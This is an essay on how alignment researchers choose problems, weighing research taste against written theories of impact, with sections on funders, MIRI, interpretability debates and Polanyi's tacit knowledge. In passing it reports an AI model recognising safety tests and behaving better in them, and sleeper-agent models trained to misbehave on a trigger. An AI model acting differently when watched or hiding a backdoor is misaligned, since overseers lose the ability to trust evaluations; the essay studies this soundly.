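# Research taste and stated reasons in the choice of alignment problems

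## What is research taste, and what would it mean to justify a choice of problem?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Developers create a modern AI model by training a very large network of numbers on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so even they may not know what goal, if any, the model is acting on. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that present methods would lead to severe misalignment if developers scaled them up far enough. ARC thinks practitioners might adapt before the failures became catastrophic, but that adopting better methods well in advance would lower the risk. Much alignment work therefore prepares for systems that do not exist yet.

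There are many more possible projects than people to do them, so each researcher has to choose. Experienced researchers often rely on a judgment they cannot fully put into words, which they call research taste. Funders, colleagues and critics often want explicit reasons, above all an explanation of how the work would make advanced AI less dangerous. Alignment researchers disagree about how far taste is enough to justify a choice and how far researchers who rely on it should have to give others an argument.

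### The main terms

Research taste is the judgment a researcher uses to pick problems, experiments and leads when no rule settles the choice. Practitioners define it similarly. *Research Taste*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, describes it as an intuition that guides people towards productive lines of inquiry. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) describes it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. If one method scores higher than another on the same test, choosing between them doesn't require taste. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) places taste early in a project, when a scientist must decide which direction to take and has no reliable short-term objective to measure it against.

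"Taste" can be descriptive, meaning whatever a person tends to choose, as in a taste for bitter food, or evaluative, meaning the ability to choose well. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models predict which topics human researchers will pursue, uses the descriptive sense and warns that closely matching researchers' choices does not by itself imply higher research quality. Every researcher has taste in the descriptive sense, so the dispute is over whether experienced researchers have good taste and how anybody would know.

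Tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge that a person shows in what they can do or recognise but cannot fully state. Most native English speakers hear at once that "a red big car" is wrong, but few can give the rule. Groups can have such knowledge too. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes the judgment of editors, reviewers and grant panels as collective tacit knowledge, which sits in a field's practices and is not fully articulated by any single participant. Because "knowledge" implies getting things right, a mistaken hunch is not tacit knowledge, and calling research taste tacit knowledge assumes that it is reliable.

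A stated justification is a set of reasons for a choice, put into words so that another person can examine them. It can be incomplete, and it doesn't have to record what actually moved the researcher, since a reason can be good even if she thought of it afterwards. A theory of impact, which many writers call a "theory of change", is a stated justification that sets out a chain of steps from a piece of research to a better outcome, here lower risk from advanced AI. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives a very short one for a branch of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model: researchers who apply their skills to concrete problems can quickly develop tools for monitoring and controlling models, and those tools will help with real safety issues such as detecting hidden goals. "The question is deep and nobody has an answer" is also a stated justification,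 but it contains no theory of impact.

### One researcher and two projects

A hypothetical interpretability researcher with a year to spend and two candidate projects illustrates the difference. She studies what Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, calls a jumble of tens of thousands of numbers, which a model uses to process information and produce its words or actions.

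The testing project starts from a known problem. Developers test models before release, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a real case. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a misalignment rate of 0%, because the model had become much better at spotting tests. An Anthropic team then subtracted a pattern corresponding to test awareness from the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The researcher in the example would look for a way of doing this that still works on stronger models.

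The backtracking project starts from a pattern she noticed in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, as many current models do. These models sometimes break off with a word such as "Wait" and try another approach. Just before they do, their internal activity takes on a regular shape that she has not seen elsewhere, and she would like to know what it is.

Over lunch, a colleague asks which project she will take, and she says the backtracking one. The pattern looks too regular to be noise, and it feels like the kind of thing that turns out to matter. The testing project seems to her like a fix that will work for only one generation of models. When he asks why she thinks so, she has little to add.

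Her colleague can still look up what she chose in earlier years and what came of it. He can show her plots to another experienced researcher, without mentioning her opinion, and see whether that researcher reacts the same way. He can ask what result would make her drop the project, and hold her to the answer. But he can't find the mistake, if there is one. If he has the opposite hunch, they can only compare hunches, and the more senior person will probably win.

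Then a funder asks her for a theory of impact. For the testing project she writes five steps:

1. Capable models will recognise many safety tests and behave better in them than in ordinary use.
2. Some pattern inside the model registers that it is in a test, and researchers can find that pattern and suppress it.
3. With the pattern suppressed, the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use.
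4. The method goes on working for later and more capable models.
5. Developers use it before release, and they fix or hold back the models that do badly.

Now the colleague can disagree with one step and accept the rest. Sonnet 4.5 provides a precedent for models recognising tests. He could learn something about whether researchers can suppress that recognition from a few weeks of experiments on a current model. He may worry more about whether the model then behaves naturally, since the intervention could have side effects, which might include some of the bad behaviour that appears. What developers do with a bad result before a release isn't a machine learning question, so he might consult someone who knows how companies make that decision.

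He can also ask her how likely each step is. Suppose she gives each of the five steps an 80% chance of holding if the earlier steps hold. The chance that the whole chain holds is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. If he persuades her that the method has only a 30% chance of carrying over to later models, the figure falls to about 12%. Neither figure measures the project's value, since the project might help in a way she did not write down, but the two of them now know which step they disagree about.

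Google DeepMind recommends a further check at the point where the chain reaches an experiment. Researchers can rarely study future models directly, so they work on a "proxy task", something measurable on a present model that stands in for the real goal. A colleague can ask whether success at the task would change anyone's mind about progress towards that goal. The post gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would do very well on a benchmark made of such cases but miss strategic deception.

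Writing down theories of impact also lets a critic examine a whole field's reasons. Nanda's *A Long List of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* gives twenty, and *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* examines that list and rejects most of them.

The researcher gets less far with the backtracking project. If she understood why a model abandons a line of reasoning, developers might be able to tell when the written reasoning leaves out the real cause, and might build a monitor based on that. She could add two more steps, but she suspects she would be making them up. The testing project has the stronger case on paper, but she still thinks the backtracking project is better.

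Her colleague cannot learn from either document whether the steps influenced her choice, or whether some third project would have been better than both. He also has to allow for the fact that a chain of steps is easier to write for the testing project, whatever its worth, because that project has a built-in end point. Google DeepMind makes some room for the other kind of work, which it calls exploratory and says requires more "research taste". In a companion post, it wants at least one somewhat plausible story of how such work helps, but does not insist on a single confident theory of change. The backtracking project could meet that standard.

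### What defenders of taste may be claiming

Someone who sides with the researcher's answer at lunch may mean that researchers cannot fully state their reasons. Or he may mean that their unstated judgment is reliable, so projects that experienced people pick by feel turn out well more often than projects picked some other way. Or he may mean that demanding reasons does harm, for example because the funder's request pushes the researcher into the testing project, or because trying to explain her judgment makes it worse.

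People often conflate these claims, but none of them follows from another. A gambler may feel sure of a number without being able to say why, and he loses as often as everyone else. A doctor who works from a good checklist is reliable and can explain exactly what she did. An applicant who could state all her reasons may still lose a month to writing them up for a committee, so the demand for reasons can do harm even when none of them are tacit. The researcher's taste could also be both excellent and impossible to put into words, and the funder's demand could still do her almost no harm, because she could write up her steps in an afternoon and go on choosing by feel.

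The claims also call for different evidence. Testing whether researchers can state their reasons means comparing the reasons they give with what can be shown to have influenced them. Testing whether their judgment is reliable means scoring their choices against results, including the choices of people whose hunches came to nothing. To find out whether the demand for reasons does harm, one would have to compare similar people choosing problems with and without it. Anyone who argues that funders should stop asking for reasons because experts can't fully state them has skipped the question of whether the experts' judgment is reliable.

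### What critics of taste may be objecting to

The complaints against taste are just as easy to confuse. One is that nobody can check it, because a good hunch and a bad one look the same to others until results arrive. Another is that nobody can teach it, because a student who hears "take the backtracking project" doesn't learn how to choose the next one.

Critics also suspect that taste hides other motives. Perhaps the researcher chose the backtracking project because she already has the software for it, enjoys the mathematics, or wants a discovery with her name on it. *Two rules for good research taste* warns against getting "nerd-sniped by methods with attractive equations". To nerd-snipe someone is to capture their attention with a puzzle whose appeal has little to do with its importance. A researcher can have such motives without being dishonest, because people engaged in motivated reasoning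 often don't notice that they are steering towards the conclusion they want.

Answering one complaint may not answer the others. If the researcher writes down in advance how likely she thinks the project is to produce a particular result, her colleague can later score the forecast without hearing any reasons, but the student gains nothing from it. The student might acquire her taste by working next to her for two years, but an outsider would still be no better able to check it.

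Written reasons are a doubtful way to expose hidden motives in particular. A researcher who wants the backtracking project because she likes its equations can argue sincerely for it and find every weak step in the case for its rival. She may also confabulate, which means giving in good faith a reason that did not cause her choice. A critic who demands reasons in order to expose motives assumes that people act on the reasons they give.

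### Who is asking

Whether a reason is adequate depends on who it is for. A researcher justifying a problem to herself can use private shorthand and has nobody to impress. She wants to find out whether she is still excited about the problem when she looks at it again. Google DeepMind suggests that people doing exploratory work stop every few days to ask what the big idea is and whether they have gone down a rabbit hole. The weakness of this exercise is that researchers judge their own answers.

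A mentor knows the field, so the researcher can show him a plot where an outsider would need three pages of explanation. The mentor may not even want an argument. In one of Olah's exercises, a mentor rates a list of ideas from 1 to 10, and the researcher discusses with him only the ratings they still disagree on after reflection. A mentor can also agree provisionally, look at the first results in a fortnight, and change his mind.

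The funder is in a harder position because he may not be able to read the plot, has to compare the project with forty unlike it, and may answer to donors of his own. He therefore needs legible reasons, meaning ones an outsider can understand and check. The applicant knows that money depends on her reply, so she has a motive to write what he would like to read. Still, a theory of impact is only one thing he might ask for. *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes the grantmaker Oliver Habryka on a grant for a line of alignment research that he thought very unlikely to yield much concrete progress on the core problems. Habryka endorsed the researcher's way of working but not the direction, and he thought it necessary to have talked to people in the field whose judgment he trusted and who were excited by the work.

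So a person can believe without contradiction that researchers should always question their own hunches and discuss them with a mentor, but that funders should not question them. Much of the disagreement over "justifying" research is between people who have different audiences in mind.

### Why the choice matters more in alignment

In a large science without urgent deadlines, a researcher's bad choice of problem does little harm, because somebody else is probably working on the better one. Alignment is smaller and more urgent. Wiblin estimates that hundreds of people work on mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out a model's internal mechanisms, up from a handful five years earlier. For the more practical branch that Google DeepMind favours, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. One full-time researcher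 therefore does about 2 to 3% of that branch's work in a year.

Time may also be short. Google DeepMind's team is unsure when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will arrive, but it finds two to five years plausible enough that it particularly values work that pays off by then. A one-year project would take between a fifth and half of that time. The researcher who follows her taste into the backtracking project might not get a second try, and neither might the one who follows a tidy theory of impact into the testing project.

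In most sciences, people can settle an argument about taste by waiting to see whose problems proved fruitful. Alignment researchers may have to wait a long time, because the systems they most want to make safe don't exist yet, and early results can mislead them. For example, someone who saw only Anthropic's first result for Sonnet 4.5, which was 0% misalignment, would have counted it as a success. The last steps of a written theory of impact are also hard to confirm in advance, because they concern models that nobody has built and decisions that no company has yet had to make.

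## What reasons are alignment researchers asked to give, and who objects?

Many people who work on alignment, and some who fund it, belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways to do the most good. *Reasoning Transparency*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2017 for the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), set out a standard for written argument that the movement has taken up. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who reposted it there called reasoning transparency a key value of the movement.

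### Reasoning transparency

Muehlhauser wants to help someone who has finished a report decide how far to change her mind. He asks writers to open with a summary that links to the sections supporting it, show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. He describes an extreme model, a charity review with 125 endnotes by GiveWell, which recommends charities. He thinks most writers shouldn't go to that much trouble.

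The support can be weak as long as the writer labels it. Muehlhauser's list of acceptable kinds ranges from careful examination of studies to a vague impression from conversations and "a general intuition you have about how the world works". A writer who can't give much of the reasoning can still be transparent by admitting it. One of his examples is his own report on which animals are conscious, which gives a probability for each species and a table comparing the species on four factors. A reader might assume that he calculated the probabilities from the factors. He told readers that he had arrived at the probabilities by intuition, then thought about what seemed to be influencing him, and filled in the table last.

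The interpretability researcher with two candidate projects could meet this standard without inventing reasons. She could write that she prefers the backtracking project because of a hunch she got from looking at a few dozen plots, and that she thinks the project has a one in four chance of leading to something a developer could use. Her colleague would then know what the hunch was based on, but not whether it was a good one.

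On LessWrong, readers press for reasons in the comments. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argued that researchers should favour safety problems that the people in charge overlook, but he named none. Many readers asked for examples, and one said that his cynical side saw the post as navel-gazing. Dai then listed examples in a second post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*.

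### Bets that a funder cannot fully defend

A year before Muehlhauser's piece, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, explained in *Hits-based Giving* (2016) why readers should not expect a full written defence of its grants. He suspected that in philanthropy, as in venture capital, a few enormous successes account for much of the good. A $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths prevents as many on average as one certain to prevent 500. Karnofsky was therefore willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

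He worried that staff considering a grant might think ahead to the public write-up and shy away if the case was complicated and relied on scattered information. They would then drift towards causes that are easy to explain to outsiders, which probably have plenty of support already. To prevent this, Open Philanthropy had staff recommend grants in internal documents, and other staff wrote the public version after decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

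Karnofsky still wanted reasons from his staff, but he never required them to explain all of their thinking. He questioned them about whatever looked most doubtful and planned to ease off as he came to trust them. He most hoped for grants where the idea sounded strange at first but the staff member had already thought about every objection he raised. Such questioning is a good way to find out whether someone knows a subject, but it is less good for finding out whether they are right, because a well-read person can have an answer ready for every objection to a bad idea.

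He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective giving, and he acknowledged that it was sometimes difficult to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. Staff had to disclose such connections to decision-makers, but he thought that Open Philanthropy would miss some of its best grants if it refused advice from friends. According to a footnote, in August 2017 the organisation stopped writing publicly about its personal relationships with partner organisations. In its *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Open Philanthropy also dropped the aim of explaining its thinking so fully that outsiders could follow and criticise every decision. It considered that aim right for GiveWell, whose main job is to advise the public.

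Coefficient Giving expects more of applicants in the current version of the policy, *Hits-Based Giving*. The funder tries to support only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs", and it turns a project down if it isn't sure what success would look like. Its staff forecast each grant's odds of success and track the forecasts. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. The 2016 warning about justification in writing no longer appears, although the funder still doesn't require strong evidence or expert consensus.

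The backtracking project could pass part of this. The researcher could define success as using the pattern inside the model to predict when the model is about to abandon a line of reasoning, and a funder could check a year later whether she had succeeded. She wouldn't need to say how this makes AI less dangerous. But Coefficient Giving also asks whether a grant has a clear and tractable path to improving lives, and to answer that she would need the extra steps she suspects she would be making up.

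### MIRI's undisclosed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment nonprofit, went further than Karnofsky. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. He added that he was telling readers what he believed but not necessarily why.

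Soares called the aim of MIRI's research "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, at ten he was confused about infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. By twenty he no longer was, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Outsiders have little by which to judge this kind of research while it is under way. Soares conceded that, for the time being, people had to recognise MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

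One reason for keeping results private was that an insight into how to build a controllable AI might also help somebody build a more powerful one, and it is hard to tell beforehand which insights will. Soares also expected faster progress if his researchers weren't "feeling pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences". MIRI had tried closed retreats where everybody knew nothing would get out, and researchers reported thinking more freely there.

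Those reports are weak evidence against asking for reasons. They come from the researchers themselves, and Soares attributed most of their new freedom to the fact that they no longer worried about dangerous ideas. He thought that not having to imagine how their work would look to others also freed up attention, but he didn't count that as a major consideration on its own.

Soares compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the notebooks of the nineteenth-century physicist Michael Faraday. Faraday had an intuition for electricity and magnetism that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed it in a few equations, and after that most scientists could skip the notebooks. Soares concluded that someone in Faraday's position needn't promote his notebooks. But Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, and under MIRI's policy an outside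 researcher who might have done the same for MIRI's ideas could have read them only if MIRI chose to share them.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, it would get less feedback from other scientists, and prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved their money. Inside MIRI, though, researchers could now share ideas first and consider the danger only before releasing them more widely. Colleagues could therefore still argue about their ideas over lunch, but funders lost most of what they might have examined.

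### Interpretability, from Nanda's list to Google DeepMind

The longest public argument about theories of impact in alignment began with Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). Nanda, then at Anthropic, did mechanistic interpretability research and had heard many explanations of how it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. To think about them more clearly, he collected 19 in a post that took him between one and three hours to write, and suggested that readers rate each out of ten. A small discussion group that did so rated "a force-multiplier on alignment research" highest. A moderator who featured the post wrote that he had long had a vague sense that interpretability should help somehow, but had found it surprisingly hard to explain how.

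The exercise revealed a disagreement between Nanda, who was keen on auditing finished models for signs of deception, and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who preferred to use the tools during training. Shah compared what must be true for each plan to help. If an audit finds nothing wrong, the model would have been fine without it. If it finds a dangerous model, the developer can hold that model back, but somebody else may then build and release one like it. So the audit helps only if people were unsure about the danger, the evidence convinces most of them, and the resulting delay makes a difference. Using the tools in training helps only if training would otherwise produce a deceptive model and the tools prevent it.

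A year later Shah added that he had undersold auditing. If rivals know that a company audits its models deeply, they may worry less about what it will release and feel less need to race. Writing out the steps had made his preference easy to discuss, but he had still missed this way an audit could help.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie set out to criticise Nanda's list and ended up also criticising the field's priorities. He argued that anything one wants to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it. He thought that using it to catch deception was out of reach, and that publishing tools that worked might help people build more capable models. He also thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work. The best theory of impact he could find was outreach, because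 the subject attracts students. Segerie said at the start that he had erred on the side of making his claims too strong, so that readers would dispute precise points.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, disputed the whole approach in a comment on Segerie's post, calling it "very much the wrong type of reasoning to do about novel scientific research". He argued that people can seldom foresee what a major discovery will make possible. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to give a practical justification for astronomy. Ngo thought that alignment researchers spend too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcome they want, which he called backchaining, and too little following lines of investigation that give useful feedback now. He added that most machine learning researchers make the opposite mistake.

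Ngo did give a reason for doing interpretability. He said it was the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works, and that this was enough to recommend it. The backtracking researcher could say much the same about her project. Because Ngo had stated his reason, another commenter on the post could answer it, replying that anyone who wants a principled understanding should pursue it directly, for example through the mathematical theories of deep learning that academics already study.

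Ngo's historical examples are less useful for choosing between projects. A researcher whose work will lead nowhere can also point out that nobody foresaw the uses of electricity, so the comparison doesn't help a funder tell her apart from a Faraday. Galileo also had no deadline, while alignment researchers may have one. Ngo's point works better as a warning against rejecting projects because they lack a theory of impact, since that lack is weak evidence against research whose results nobody can yet picture.

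*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply to Segerie, argues that a critic who dismisses a whole field has to show that it makes no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. A defender can therefore assume that future models resemble present ones in some plausible ways, and doesn't have to answer every "what if". A funder with forty proposals, however, can't pay for every project that might help and needs to know which will do the most good.

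Nanda largely agreed with the replies by Ngo and Shah. In a later comment on his list, he wrote that he went back and forth on whether researchers should think about theories of impact day to day or just try to do good science. Either way, he preferred having several theories in mind to working backwards from one fragile theory. Nanda, Ngo and Karnofsky don't hold the strong view that researchers owe nobody a reason for their choices. Soares said MIRI would explain less, but he gave the reasons at length.

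Segerie later reviewed his own post claim by claim, marking how likely he now thought each one was to be right. He had been too confident that researchers could not list the features a model uses. He was surprised by how well sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, had worked, because friends of his had tried the idea without success. He was also surprised by an Anthropic experiment in which a simple probe of internal activity could catch "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave badly in response to a trigger. He thought he had basically been wrong to say that the world was not coordinated enough for researchers to publish interpretability work.

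He stood by other claims, and still couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task, although he mentioned a company that claimed to have one. Sparse autoencoders captured only about 65% of the variation in a model's activity, so he thought they would produce a very poor copy of the model. He also doubted that autoencoders trained only on data without a sleeper agent's trigger would reveal its deception.

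Experimental results therefore accounted for most of the change in Segerie's estimates of what interpretability can do. He made one concession that sounds more like Ngo's argument, that he should have been more charitable to the value of understanding models, but he did not say what had persuaded him. His written claims also mattered, because they were specific enough for him and his readers to see which ones the new results contradicted.

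Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) resembles Segerie's position, but the resemblance is poor evidence that his arguments changed the team's mind. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique, the post urges the field to turn from ambitious attempts to understand models towards work that shows measurable progress on safety. Such work has to compete with simpler methods that never look inside a model, and Segerie expected interpretability to lose that competition. But Nanda, who leads the team, had sided with Segerie's opponents, and one of the team's own examples is a successful experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's test awareness revealed bad behaviour.

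*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic approach favors work that passes tests over work that produces understanding, because looking inside a model takes extra effort and researchers judge the results against methods that don't require it. Its example is tools that turn a model's internal activity into a written explanation. Users can't trace which part of the activity led to the explanation, and the tool may invent the thoughts they hoped to monitor. The paper asks researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measured result.

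Orgad, Barez and colleagues take the other side in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They think the field mainly lacks criteria for judging its work, and they propose asking whether a finding enables concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. Even a good explanation of backtracking would do badly by that criterion if no developer could use it. Both camps ask researchers for something others can examine, but a researcher who accepts Orgad and colleagues' criterion has more reason to choose the testing project.

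### Problems that decision-makers overlook

A funder would use the word "legible" for a reason, but Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) uses it for a safety problem that company leaders and government policymakers can see and understand. Dai assumes they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI while such a problem is plainly unsolved. Solving it therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they don't notice. So work on highly legible problems may do little good, or even do harm, and making an overlooked problem legible may be almost as valuable as solving it. Dai's list of overlooked problems includes the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

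A problem can be illegible in Dai's sense even when the researcher working on it can give all her reasons. She might write ten clear pages on why philosophical competence matters, and a minister might still not follow them or might never read them. She could look for better examples or a more patient reader. Conversely, everyone at an AI company may understand the problem that models behave better in tests, while an engineer there picks one of six possible remedies by feel and can't explain why, even to a patient reader.

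The difference matters when a funder turns somebody down. Dai expects problems that leaders overlook to be harder for researchers and funders to see too, and therefore neglected. That is a reason for funders to read unfamiliar arguments more patiently, but not to accept a proposal that contains no argument. An applicant with only a hunch may be tempted to say that her problem is illegible.

Dai thinks this argument had guided his choice of problems intuitively before he could state it. It came to him one morning as he woke up, and he believes his mind had been trying to explain one of his own reactions. He had often said that he wanted more philosophers in alignment, yet he felt bad when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on it. He realised that he wanted philosophers to work on the problems that others were missing.

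Once Dai had written his argument down, readers could find the step they doubted. One questioned the assumption that leaders hold back an AI when they can see an unsolved problem, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Dai also raised an objection that he attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Solving a less legible problem may require solving more legible ones first, so researchers may need to learn to align present models before they can align much stronger ones. Dai replied that he would still ask whether there were even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

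## Why might choosing a problem need knowledge that cannot be stated?

Wei Dai acted on his argument before he could put it into words, though he eventually did. Michael Polanyi, a distinguished chemist who became a philosopher, thought that scientists could never put such reasoning completely into words. He set out his theory in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) begins from the claim that no rules can account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. If he was right, researchers cannot give funders a complete justification for their choice of problem.

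### From clues to a face

Most people can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers but can't say how they do it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, pointed out that any description they gave would usually fit millions of other people. The British police had a file of 550 eyes, lips, chins and other facial features from which a witness could put together a likeness, but the likeness was only one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking about.

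Polanyi explains this with two kinds of awareness. When you recognise a friend, you attend to her face, which he calls focal awareness. You also rely on clues, such as the set of her eyes, without attending to them, which he calls subsidiary awareness. Polanyi says that we attend *from* the clues *to* the thing they jointly point to, and he calls the act of joining the clues tacit knowing.

You could never notice some of the clues, such as the tiny movements of your own eye muscles. Others stop working as clues when you focus on them. For example, if you say "table" twenty times and listen to the sound, the word loses its meaning. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to keep playing.

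Polanyi drew support from an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but couldn't identify the syllables when asked. So people can learn something without being able to say what they have learned. The experiment doesn't show that nobody could state this knowledge, since the experimenters knew which syllables preceded a shock. In a later study, some subjects consciously avoided the shocks.

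Polanyi thought that scientific discovery differs from this kind of recognition only in degree. He described scientific intuition as "a work-a-day skill for scientific guessing with a chance of guessing right". On his account, a problem is a gap in a group of clues that point towards something unknown. A scientist who calls the problem good implies that she can find the unknown thing herself and that it will be worth the effort. When the interpretability researcher says that her backtracking pattern looks too regular to be noise, she may be reporting as much as she can, because she is relying on the plots while focusing on whatever produces the pattern.

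### The argument from the *Meno*

So far this is a description of how choosing a problem might work. Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, whose starting point is that "we can know more than we can tell", also tried to prove that it must work this way. He took the proof from Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue in which Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something he doesn't know. The web page *more Meno* reproduces the passage, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

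1. Suppose that people can state everything they know.
2. Then a scientist with a problem either can state what she is looking for or doesn't know what it is.
3. If she can state it, she already has the answer, and there is no problem.
4. If she doesn't know what it is, she can't expect to find anything.
5. So if people could state everything they know, nobody could look for an unknown solution and find it.
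6. Scientists do look for unknown solutions, and they find them.
7. So scientists know some things that they cannot state, including an intimation of what they are looking for.

*Polanyi on the Meno Paradox (1974)*, a short reply in *Philosophy of Science*, argues that this version of the paradox is easy to defeat without appealing to tacit knowing. The third step is faulty, because a person can know what she is looking for without having it.

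A person can know how to test a solution without knowing the solution. Suppose someone wants a whole number between 1 and 8,051 that divides 8,051 exactly. She can state the test completely, and anyone can apply it to any number, but she may have no idea which number will pass. She can try 2, 3, 4 and so on until she reaches 83, which works because 83 × 97 = 8,051. She knew what she was looking for but still had a problem to solve, and she solved it without any intimation of the answer.

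The third step seems plausible because "knowing what you are looking for" can mean either knowing a description that the answer has to fit or knowing the answer itself. A scientist needs the first to begin her search and gets the second at the end of it. Once we separate these meanings, the argument no longer proves that she needs knowledge she cannot state.

### What a test leaves open

The reply still doesn't explain why anyone should look for a divisor of 8,051 rather than of 8,053. Countless questions have clear tests, and most of them aren't worth a year of work. The backtracking researcher has a clear test for her project, but she could write equally clear tests for a hundred other patterns, so she can't use the tests to choose which pattern to study.

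Most research problems also have too many possible answers for anyone to try them all. Polanyi thought that no inquiry could succeed unless the scientist could sense that she was getting closer to a solution. The search for a divisor shows that this claim is too strong, but it is more believable for a question like the researcher's, where she has no list of candidates.

Scientists need some way of judging which problems are promising, but Polanyi needs a further argument to show that they cannot state how they do it. Hosinski (1983), in *Process, Insight, and Empirical Method*, reconstructs one from Polanyi's books. Scientists are supposed to choose fruitful problems before they know what they will discover, so they can't judge a problem by its results. According to Hosinski, Polanyi concluded that recognising a good problem is itself a tacit foreknowledge of something undiscovered.

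A researcher might simply choose problems that resemble earlier problems that worked out well. Oil companies choose where to drill in a similar way. They don't know beforehand what oil lies under a field, so they drill where the rock resembles rock that has yielded oil before, and their geologists can write down many of the signs they use. The researcher may not have listed the resemblances she relies on, but someone might be able to.

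Polanyi could answer that a list would never be enough, because somebody has to apply it. A researcher following a rule to prefer unusually regular patterns still has to recognise one. Polanyi gives the example of a person who has memorised a driving manual but never seen a car. To drive, she must match the words to the pedals and practise until she no longer thinks about the text. In his view, all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, so no knowledge can be wholly explicit.

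If that is true, it is true of everything people do. An accountant also relies on tacit knowledge when she reads a column of figures, but her clients still expect her to show her working. If Polanyi's point excused scientists from giving reasons, it would excuse her too. A more modest claim remains, that people who choose problems well probably rely on some clues they haven't listed. We can't settle that claim by appealing to the *Meno*, because it is about how researchers think.

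### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances when people propose bold conjectures and try to refute them. In a preface written in 1958, he warned against an "obscurantist faith in the expert's special skill, and in his personal knowledge and authority". He didn't name his target, but Hosinski notes that Popper later confirmed it was Polanyi. Popper's objection is that if an expert can't state his grounds, others can't check them for mistakes and have to take his word.

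Popper could accept that scientists have hunches and that no rule produces good ones. As Hosinski explains, he left the forming of hypotheses to psychology and confined the logic of science to testing them. He objected to the idea that other people should trust a hunch. This only partly helps a funder, who has to spend the money before the hypothesis is tested.

Polanyi and Popper hardly debated the question in public. In *Michael Polanyi and Karl Popper*, Jacobs and Mullins found a 1965 letter in which Polanyi thought a controversy between them might develop in the next few years, but what little there was stayed mostly private. Polanyi's answer therefore has to come from his other writings.

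One reason is that explicit instructions are sometimes useless. A person who puts on spectacles that swap left and right blunders about for days, even though he knows he only has to swap the two back. A cyclist travelling at speed *v* who is tipping over at an angle *a* should steer into a curve with a radius proportional to *v*²/*a*, but learning this formula won't keep him upright. In his 1952 paper "The Stability of Beliefs", Polanyi also argued that a scientist has no rule for telling bold risks from reckless ones. He thought that "caution" was a word of approval for doubt that succeeds, and that the word gave no guidance on how to doubt successfully.

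Polanyi, accused of mystery-mongering, replied that the power to make discoveries is no more mysterious than the power to see. The comparison helps him less than he thought, because we can test whether a witness recognises faces. We put the right man in a line of strangers, and if she picks him, we trust her without needing her reasons. A scientist who wants the same trust for her choice of problems needs a similar record of choosing well.

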